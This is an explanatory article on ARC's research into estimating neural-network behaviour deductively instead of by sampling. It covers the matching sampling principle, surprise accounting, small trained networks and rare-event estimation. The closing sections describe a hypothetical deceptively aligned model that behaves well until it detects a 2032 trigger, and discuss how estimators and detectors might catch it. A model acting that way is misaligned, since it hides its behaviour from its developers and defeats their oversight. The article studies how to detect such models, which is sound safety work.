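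ARC therefore recommends averaging the squared error over many networks. A low-compute way to do this is to add random noise to the trained weights, run the estimator on each noisy copy, and compare the result with a new reference value for that copy. The noise must be large enough to change the accuracy significantly. For example, if the copies' accuracies are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, even the best constant guess has a typical error of 10 points, no better than sampling with 15 runs.

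Training new networks from different random seeds is a better test, but it takes more compute. Noisy copies are damaged versions of a single network, so they share its peculiarities, and the noise may destroy a balance that training produced. In the ten-weight network, for example, 1% noise would ruin the match to one part in 2,000 that keeps its error rate so low. Retrained networks don't have this problem, but ARC has released only five more of the 432-weight size. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the average of five squared errors has a standard deviation of 63% of its expected value, compared with 10% for an average over 200 networks.

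An estimator could pass both tests without being deductive. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, raised this problem when someone suggested a public contest on trained networks. Contestants could use a lot of compute in advance to fit a predictor that maps weights to measured outputs, and this predictor would be much harder to beat with deductive methods.

### The matching sampling principle

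ARC calls its conjecture that deduction can match sampling, given suitable advice, the matching sampling principle. ARC's first version, from 2025, says that every architecture has an estimator with the following property. For every setting of the weights there is an explanation, no longer than a constant times the number of weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

- the estimator takes at most a constant times 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network;
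- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- the estimator is mechanistic, which is ARC's word for deductive.

The first two conditions describe how sampling performs with 1/ε² runs. For accuracy, the variance is p(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, the estimator therefore has about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its estimate for the 432-weight network must be within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy.

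The explanation describes structure that the estimator would otherwise miss. Consider a circuit that returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. If the bits are independent, fair coin tosses, treating the two conditions as independent gives a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both conditions, and an explanation only needs to include that fact. For real networks, ARC expects explanations that may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, but only the estimator has to be able to use them.

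In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only ten of its input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits look like coin tosses. With time for 512 runs, a deductive estimator can evaluate half of the settings and count each of the others as ½. Its typical error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Deduction's relative advantage is smallest at this budget. With ten runs, the typical error is 1.6 points for deduction and 16 for sampling, and with 1,024 runs the deductive estimate is exact. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

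### When the explanation contains the answer

The first version has a loophole. The explanation for the 432-weight network could consist of the number 0.953, which the estimator would simply return.

ARC fixes this by giving the network a second input, called the context, which is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator has to predict the network's average output for that context, and the error condition applies to the average over contexts. For the second-argmax networks, the context could be the first three numbers in the list. The estimator might then have to work out how often the network is right on lists that begin 0.3, −1.2, 0.9. An explanation about as long as the list of weights is too short to store the answer for every context, so it has to contain something more general about how the network works.

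Adding noise to the weights has a similar effect if someone writes the explanation before choosing the noise, because the explanation can't list the accuracy of every noisy copy.

The error condition can't apply to every context, because a network might run the context as a computer program. An explanation written in advance could not describe the structure of every possible program.

Even with this repair, the principle is only a claim that a good explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way to find it. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant times as long as the training. The error condition now applies to the average over seeds as well as contexts, much like the test on retrained networks. If explaining took as much computation as training, it would double the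 computation needed to produce a network, which ARC considers a small sacrifice if it prevents a catastrophe.

An algorithm may need to follow a network's training because the finished weights can obscure the network's structure. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no fast algorithm can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC concedes that, in the worst case, standard analysis of the weights would be hopeless for a network scrambled this way. An algorithm that follows the training could instead record each piece of structure as it forms.

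The estimator does not have to check the explanation. Suppose the training algorithm tries a million random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high partly by luck, which no structure in the weights accounts for. The explaining algorithm can report the effect of luck because it has access to the selection process, but it has no short way to prove that effect. If the estimator had to verify such reports, ARC would multiply the estimator's time limit by the number of weights.

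Nobody knows what form the explanations should take, but ARC's best guess is some kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without examples from people, has a very short description, because the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the training, so a useful explanation might also include longer descriptions that take less time to run. ARC says it doesn't fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

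### The no-coincidence principle

Hilton argues for the matching sampling principle mainly from examples where it seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning. The best example is wide random networks, where cumulant propagation provably matches sampling for polynomial activation functions. However, those networks have no trained structure, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation of the network.

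The philosophical reasoning draws on the idea that when a calculation has a very surprising result, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the example of simulated billiard balls that turn out to favour one side of the table. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough to calculate roughly what the experiment showed. Neural networks are the exception so far, but Christiano thinks they differ only in being more complex. This track record may make the principle look stronger than it is, since people are more likely to remember the surprises they managed to explain.

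ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit C has property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C shuffles strings more or less at random, each of these inputs has a 1/2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we expect about 2ⁿ such outputs. For n = 10, that is 1,024 outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so it is very hard to believe that a circuit with this property has it by chance.

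The conjecture is that a fast program V can check explanations of such facts. If P(C) is true, some explanation of polynomial length must make V accept C. For 99% of random circuits, no explanation can make V accept the circuit. The second condition rules out a V that accepts everything.

V can be wrong about some circuits, so an explanation does not have to be a proof. If V were never wrong, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it. That would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption it considers plausible, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture riskier, because the stronger versions allow V fewer errors and so come closer to NP = coNP.

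Proving the conjecture would not prove the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is about explaining a yes-or-no property, and it allows any polynomial amount of space and time for both the explanation and the checking. The principle requires an estimator that produces a number and performs as well as sampling at every budget.

### Objections to the matching sampling principle

The principle requires the estimator to be mechanistic, but nobody has defined "mechanistic". Without that requirement, the principle would be trivially true, because sampling already meets the time and error conditions. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's research, explains the word as "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggests judging borderline methods by whether they help with the tasks ARC cares about. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough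 to guide its research. In ARC's public contest on random networks, the main prizes depended on scores, but the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for methods chosen at ARC's discretion, with a preference for mechanistic ones.

The principle is hard to refute. If an estimator does worse than sampling, its defenders can say that it needed a better explanation. Failure on particular kinds of network is easier to recognise. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

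Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but they may be too hard to find. He puts the chance at "less than 50-50" that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it in the first place. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Others doubt the existence claim too. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, argues that the no-coincidence principle should hold for "dumb reasons" in many compressible systems, but not in general. The notes offer two versions of the principle as evidence, but a later edit says that these "don't count", so the notes don't provide a counterexample.

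The matching sampling principle covers every architecture, including one that treats its weights as a computer program and runs it for up to a million steps. ARC points out that an estimator for this architecture would lead to estimators for all the others. No one has proved anything close to such a general result.

### Surprise accounting

An estimator can have a low error without giving much insight. For example, an exact calculation that goes through every region has no error, but it may be little more than a long list of cases. ARC uses a second measure, surprise accounting, to decide whether it understands a network.

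Surprise is measured in bits. An outcome with probability 1/2ᵏ has k bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have 10 bits. To measure the total surprise of an explanation of a network's accuracy, we add up the surprise of every check the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights. For example, if one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights does as well as the trained network, selecting the trained weights took about 40 bits of optimization.

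ARC's total for the ten-weight network is about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of the two inputs has the larger coefficient in four of the six regions | 4 |
| That the two coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |

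Rescaling the neurons adds nothing because it works for any weights. Almost no surprise remains at the end because the calculation is nearly exact.

The third row looks redundant to me. In those four regions, the ratio of the two coefficients is the size of one of the recurrent weights, which the second row already compares with 1. Without the third row, the total is 36 bits. This hardly affects ARC's conclusion, which is only that the total "plausibly" matches the amount of optimization. ARC reasons that training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions almost equal, but it didn't measure how many bits of optimization training supplied.

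Checking regions one by one cannot give a full understanding of a much deeper network. If each weight of the 432-weight network takes 32 bits, the weights hold 13,824 bits in total, and the amount of optimization cannot exceed that. The network may have as many as 10³³ regions, and checking even a tiny fraction of them would use up those bits.

### The 32-weight network

The 32-weight network, which is right 98.5% of the time, takes only three numbers as input, so Girard's theorem can give its exact accuracy in about a million operations. With the same compute, sampling could run the network about 14,000 times and estimate its accuracy with an error of about 0.1 percentage points. The exact method is therefore more accurate than sampling with that much compute, but it gives no estimate with much less.

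ARC used approximate symmetries to save compute. Its hand-built network for lists of two numbers has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of both numbers swaps the roles of the two neurons, and the network is right on the new list exactly when it is right on the old one, so we need to analyse only half of the regions. The symmetries in the trained 32-weight network are only approximate, so treating them as exact saves operations but adds some error.

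ARC produced two estimates that rely on different symmetries and use different amounts of compute. It measured their errors on noisy copies of the network and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC also believes it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the ten-weight network. The analysis led to a better, hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time.

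Roughly matching sampling on a trained network is an achievement, but a narrow one. People found the symmetries by studying this network, and the only test ARC describes uses noisy copies of it, which partly share those symmetries. A network trained from another seed might need a new analysis.

### The 432-weight network

ARC has nothing comparable for the 432-weight network, although it has approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons. These formulas use the largest number so far, and two of them leave out one earlier number when finding it. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. A network with one such maximum for each omitted position has the information it needs to solve the task.

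However, this does not explain how often the network fails. If the network carried out such an algorithm perfectly, it would never be wrong. Its 4.7% error rate depends on how it departs from the algorithm, which the approximate formulas leave out. The 99% accuracy of ARC's hand-built 22-neuron network, used as an estimate for the trained network, would be 3.7 points too high, which is no better than sampling with 33 runs.

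The hand-built network is also a poor guide to the trained one because ARC has not found counterparts in it for most of the trained network's neurons, and they may not have any. The approximations also get worse for more complicated neurons. ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the symmetry methods that worked on the 32-weight network, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

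### Answers to the open challenge

When ARC released the networks in January 2026, it challenged readers to match sampling on the 432-weight network, and several tried in the comments. One reader approximated the inputs to four of the neurons as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance. But the reader fitted it to the network's observed behaviour rather than deriving it from the network's weights, and the remaining 0.8% could greatly affect the error rate.

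Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network was always right when he replaced every number except the two largest with zero. This suggests the errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. Hilton thought Keane was getting close and asked for an accuracy estimate that used correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed ones. Keane then worked out which neurons are active after each of the two large numbers arrives. Once these are known, the later steps combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. This describes how the network handles the two largest numbers, but estimating the accuracy would also require calculating how far the other eight shift the logits.

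About six months after the release, Hilton wrote that he knew of no work on these networks apart from the comments, and he called the progress "fairly marginal". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

A commenter on that post said that a tool called ATLAS had already calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights. According to a summary of the tool written by an AI model, the result was 0.953019, which matched a sampling estimate to all six decimal places. The code is private. The match is suspiciously close, because a sampling estimate would need about 45 billion runs to have a standard error of 0.000001. It is easier to explain if the tool sorted the errors in a sample by type and added them back up, which would always reproduce the sampling estimate. The summary does not show that the tool meets ARC's challenge,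 because it gives no operation count for the calculation and no results for noisy copies of the network.

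## What a deductive estimate is used for

Sampling gives the accuracy of almost any network to within a percentage point, so a deductive estimate has to be useful for something else. Researchers have tried it on two tasks that plain sampling does badly: adjusting a network's weights to raise its accuracy, and measuring errors too rare to appear in a sample. For both tasks, the main alternative is a more sophisticated form of sampling.

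### Why sampled accuracy has no useful gradient

Most training works by gradient descent. A program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This works only if the loss responds to small changes in the weights.

ARC's hand-built network for lists of two numbers shows how accuracy responds. Change the first −1 in W_hh to −a, where a is between 0 and 1. When x(0) is positive, the network then switches answers at x(1) = ((1 + a)/2)x(0) instead of at x(1) = x(0). Its accuracy is

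1 − (π/4 − arctan((1 + a)/2))/(2π),

which is 97.7% at a = ½. The slope there is about 0.051, so raising a by 0.001 raises the accuracy by about 0.005 percentage points. Gradient descent could follow this slope all the way to a = 1, where the network is always right.

Raising a by 0.001 changes the network's answer only on lists in a very thin wedge. If we estimate the accuracy from 1,000 random lists, there is a 95% chance that none of them lies in that wedge. For a small enough change in a, none of them does, unless one lies exactly on the boundary. The gradient of the sampled accuracy is therefore zero, and taking more samples doesn't change that. For most losses, the average gradient over random samples equals the gradient of the true loss, but this isn't true of accuracy because the score for a single list jumps between 0 and 1.

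Networks are usually trained on a smoother measure than accuracy, such as cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the network gives the correct answer a probability of p. But lowering cross-entropy doesn't always raise accuracy. With two possible answers, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 on one input lowers the loss by 0.095, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 on another lowers the loss by only 0.040, even though only the second change corrects an answer. A large network can make both improvements, but a very small one may be able to make only one.

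Wu also tried a smoothed version of accuracy itself. The margin m is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and the loss for each list is

1/(1 + exp(m/δ)),

with δ = 0.01. This is close to 0 when the network is clearly right and close to 1 when it is clearly wrong, with a steep slope in between. Only lists near the boundary affect the gradient much, as with true accuracy, but the loss needs nothing more than random samples.

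### Training on accuracy

Very small networks often get stuck during training, so Wu gave every method the same starting point. For each size of second-argmax network, Wu trained five networks on cross-entropy, each from different random weights, until they stopped improving, kept the most accurate one, and trained it further on each of the other objectives.

For lists of three numbers, Girard's theorem gives the exact accuracy, so it can serve as the training objective. In a network with three neurons, training on it raised accuracy by 1.58 percentage points, from 83.8% to 85.4%, while cross-entropy got worse. Training on the smoothed loss raised accuracy by 0.93 points. Training was still unstable with the exact gradient. Soon after the peak, at around 300 steps, accuracy fell to 83.1%, below its starting value, and took a while to recover.

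Training a network on its exact accuracy can work less well than training it on a stricter measure. In a network with two neurons, training on exact accuracy raised it from 42.52% to only 42.58%. Both neurons were often zero, which made all the logits tie, and Wu's definition of accuracy gave partial credit for ties. When Wu counted ties as errors instead, training raised accuracy under the stricter definition from 22.5% to 46.2%. Accuracy under the original definition also ended at 46.2%, 3.6 points higher than training on it directly had achieved.

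For longer lists, Wu used the pruned mixture of Gaussians as the objective, on 16 networks with 24 to 90 weights. The table compares this objective with the smoothed loss and with hook loss, a standard alternative that penalizes any margin below 1. It shows changes in true accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the network trained on cross-entropy.

| Objective | Networks improved | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
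|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned mixture | 11 of 16 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −3.1 |
| Smoothed accuracy | 14 of 16 | +1.6 | +4.1 | −1.9 |
| Hook loss | 4 of 16 | −2.0 | +1.9 | −6.7 |

Wu considers this the first compelling case of deductive estimators beating traditional machine learning, and the claim holds up against cross-entropy. Further training on cross-entropy did almost nothing for the two networks Wu checked, so the gains did not come from extra training alone. But the smoothed loss beat the pruned mixture on 13 of the 16 networks. The zero gradient is a good reason not to train on raw sampled accuracy, but training can still use samples with a smoothed loss.

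The comparison may have favoured the smoothed loss, which used more compute. Wu ran it for 500 steps, with about a million random lists in each, and ran the pruned mixture for 250. By a rough count, each step on the smallest network took well over ten times as many operations with the smoothed loss. It is unclear how much of its lead would remain if both methods used equal compute.

### Training one network to imitate another

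*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes an experiment that did match the compute. The task was distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher had random weights and 16 neurons in each of its four hidden layers, and the student had eight. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs, so the experiment did not involve accuracy.

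For one output A of the teacher and the matching output B of the student,

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation estimates every term on the right. The researchers treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, which lets the method track the covariance between teacher and student. They then trained the student by gradient descent on the estimated loss. For comparison, they also trained it the ordinary way with 36 random inputs per step, which takes about the same number of operations.

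Both methods worked over 256 steps, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. One likely reason is that covariance propagation has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

The researchers suggest another reason, which would apply to any deductive training method. A sampled gradient is noisy but correct on average, so its errors partly cancel over many steps. A deductive gradient has no noise, and its errors may keep pointing the same way. It can therefore be more accurate than a sampled gradient at every step and still train a worse network. For example, over 256 steps, independent errors of size 1 add up to about 16, while a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 25.6.

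### Errors too rare to sample

Suppose an event has probability p and we run the network N times. When p is small, the sampling estimate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). At p = 1/N, the typical error is as large as p itself. Below that, sampling has a larger mean squared error than always guessing zero.

If an event's probability is a hundredth of 1/N, a sample of N runs has a 99% chance of missing it, which gives an estimate of 0. If the event occurs once, the estimate is 1/N, a hundred times too high. A sample without the event still gives an upper limit, since the sample would include the event at least 95% of the time if its probability were above 3/N. But 10,000 runs without the event cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

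Such small probabilities can matter because people may use a model far more often than its developers test it. The inputs may also change in ways that make the event more likely.

Importance sampling is the standard remedy. Instead of drawing inputs from the real distribution p(x), we draw them from another distribution q(x) that produces the event more often. We then weight each occurrence by p(x)/q(x), so that the average still equals the true probability:

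Pr[event] = average over q of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if the event occurs, 0 otherwise).

For example, a standard Gaussian number exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. If we draw from a Gaussian centred on 5 instead, about half the numbers exceed 5, and we weight each such number x by exp(12.5 − 5x). A thousand draws then give the probability with a typical error of 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million draws to reach the same error.

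The estimate may be wrong if q misses part of the event. Suppose we want the probability that the number is above 5 or below −5. The Gaussian centred on 5 essentially never produces a number below −5, so the estimate will be half the true value, and we won't be able to detect the mistake from the sample. The ideal q would produce only inputs that cause the event, in proportion to their real probabilities, but we would already need to know the answer to construct it exactly.

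### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that one particular token gets the highest logit when the input is random, and compared importance sampling with methods that use the model's activations.

The experiments used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, random English words, and Python code ending in a colon. Each distribution drew every token independently. Running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs gave the true probabilities, and up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ then served as targets. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs,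 too few for plain sampling to be much use.

One importance sampling method changes the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together raise that logit.

Wu and Hilton call the alternative activation extrapolation. Its better version records the activations in the model's final hidden layer for 65,536 random inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which makes about 4.3 billion artificial examples. A sorting trick makes it possible to count how many produce the target token without checking each one.

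Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. The sample will contain about 6.5 unusual examples of each part, which combine into about 43 artificial occurrences. Dividing 43 by the 4.3 billion possible combinations gives 10⁻⁸, which is correct if the parts are independent. If the token depends on only one of the parts, the method does no better than plain sampling.

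Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 when the estimate is right. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the gap between logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Combining two parts of the activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
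| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess replaces plain sampling, which would return zero almost every time. Importance sampling did best at every size, and its random-walk version did best in the larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. Combining activations did better than the constant guess but worse than importance sampling.

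All the methods were still rough. An estimator that was always 3.9 times too low, or always 11 times too high, would have a loss of about 1.5. The scores also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the known probabilities of other tokens, which someone measuring an unknown risk would not have. The reference values are noisy too, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² runs.

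The activation method's one practical advantage was that it used the same 65,536 runs for all the target tokens in a distribution, while importance sampling needed new runs for each. But many more runs did not close its gap with importance sampling, because its presumption of independence was wrong often enough to limit it.

The method was also only partly deductive, since it estimated the distribution of activations from samples. Wu and Hilton had tried methods closer to covariance propagation, which follow the distribution layer by layer, but according to Wu these performed poorly because the real activations were far from Gaussian.

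Importance sampling has improved since then. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often language models give harmful answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a different version on models with up to about 2.6 billion weights, holding the input fixed and studying the randomness in how a model picks its words. Their q is a copy of the model whose weights they adjust to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They use a smooth score to guide the search towards the event, so they don't need any examples of it to start with.

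Yang and colleagues tested events in which certain tokens appear, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. They report that their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to adjust the copy. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. No deductive method has come close to these results on a trained language model.

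### Rare events in random networks

Deduction has done much better on wide networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* replaces the last ReLU with a threshold at 3, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. It applies cumulant propagation, up to the third order, to 205 random networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. The method used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

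With that many runs, plain sampling becomes worse than guessing zero at probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and plain sampling would need about 1,100 times as many runs to match that. Cumulant propagation beat the other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, but at the very lowest probabilities, no method was much better than guessing zero.

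The researchers also tried estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input by sampling, then calculating the probability from those. This did better than assuming a Gaussian but worse than cumulant propagation, so part of cumulant propagation's advantage comes from calculating the cumulants more accurately. They did not compare against importance sampling, which won on language models, so the result shows that deduction can beat plain sampling for rare events, but not that it beats the best sampling method.

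### When sampling is the better choice

Sampling is nearly always better than a deductive estimate for measuring the ordinary accuracy of a trained network. It works on any network we can run, even when we know the input distribution only through examples, and it gives a reliable estimate of its own error. For rare events in trained networks, importance sampling is the best method to try first if a search can find inputs or outputs that cause the event.

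Sampling also does better on narrow or deep random networks, where cumulant propagation does badly. Even on wide networks, the current code for cumulant propagation can lose to sampling when the two are compared by running time rather than by number of operations. It still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller or gone in deeper ones.

That leaves deduction with a few clear wins, such as the ten-weight network and wide, shallow networks before training.

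Importance sampling can also fail because it has to find examples of the event, a problem that more compute won't fix. Wu and Hilton describe a model that hashes its input with SHA-256, producing a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a particular hash. But anyone who looks at the calculation can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of any particular output as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

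### The argument from safety

ARC is interested in deduction mainly because a dangerous model could hide its behaviour in the same way. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it finds them, then does something completely different. This is a form of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but not once it is in use.

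To catch this model by testing, a tester would have to write an input that convinces it that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not be enough, since a capable model could notice other details that don't fit. Hilton proposes randomizing the details that the tester can't predict, such as the name of the president. The tester then needs only a distribution in which some inputs, however few, would be convincing, and can rely on the estimator to detect them.

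Suppose that three neurons each detect a different clue, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. If each is active on one random input in a thousand, a deductive estimator that treats them as independent puts the probability of misbehaviour at one in a billion, without finding any input that activates all three. This estimate could be far off, because the clues would appear together in a real document from 2032, but it would alert the developers to possible misbehaviour that no test had shown.

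Developers could train a model to lower a deductive estimate of its expected loss. Ordinary training has little effect on events that never appear in the training data. For example, an event that occurs on one input in a billion and has a loss of a billion adds 1 to the expected loss, but a training run with 100 million examples has a 90% chance of missing it. Lowering an importance sampling estimate would not solve this problem, because it amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, as developers already do in adversarial training. A deductive estimate could supply a gradient without anyone having to find a bad input.

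In May 2026, ARC wrote that good deductive estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model looks harmless on every training input. ARC also expects models trained on such estimates to generalise differently from ordinary ones, because deductive estimation makes different kinds of errors than sampling does.

### What the argument assumes

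The estimator needs a formal definition of the bad event. Wu imagines a detector that reads a model's proposed action and decides whether it would cause large-scale harm. The detector might be a weaker, more trustworthy model given a lot of time to think. For the sake of argument, Wu assumes that it is perfectly reliable but takes too much computation to run on every action. A real detector would make mistakes, and even a few could ruin the measurement. If it wrongly flagged one harmless action in a million, false alarms would outnumber a real one-in-a-billion catastrophe by a thousand to one. Wu therefore wants a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

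The choice of input distribution is just as difficult. At Hilton's talk, a listener asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be relevant to inputs that someone has chosen to cause one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since it also depends on thinking of plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

If a change in the input distribution makes no input more than K times as likely, it makes an event at most K times as likely. A probability of 10⁻¹² is therefore still at most one in a million after any change with K up to a million. But an adversary who picks one exact input can make K far larger than that. If an input has 20 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, each possible input has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and choosing one makes it about 10⁹⁴ times as likely. A low estimate offers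 little protection against that adversary unless the distribution already gives a reasonable share of its probability to the kinds of input they would choose.

Another listener objected that real threats would involve long interactions, not a single input that causes a single bad output. Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to follow a model through many steps, possibly including programs it writes and runs, and said that this "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

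Wu tries to narrow the task by limiting which catastrophes the estimator has to predict. If a model is working towards a harmful result, some structure inside it must represent what it is doing, and the estimator needs to account for only that structure. It can use a rough default estimate for parts of the network that training never adjusted. This narrower task would leave out harm that a model causes through ignorance, such as recommending a chemical it does not know to be toxic. Wu expects such accidents to be less severe.

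Training a model to lower an estimated risk could exploit the estimator's errors instead of making the model safer. Training on the pruned mixture went wrong in the same way for five of Wu's 16 networks, which became less accurate. Sampling reveals this mistake immediately for an accuracy of 50%, but can't reveal it for a risk of one in a trillion.

The argument also depends on estimators that work on trained networks, but existing estimators work well only on random networks and a few tiny trained ones. ARC expects an estimator to need advice for deep trained networks, and it has not shown how to produce that advice. It describes itself as "a long way from being able to train frontier models" by this method, and the student in its distillation experiment had 448 weights.
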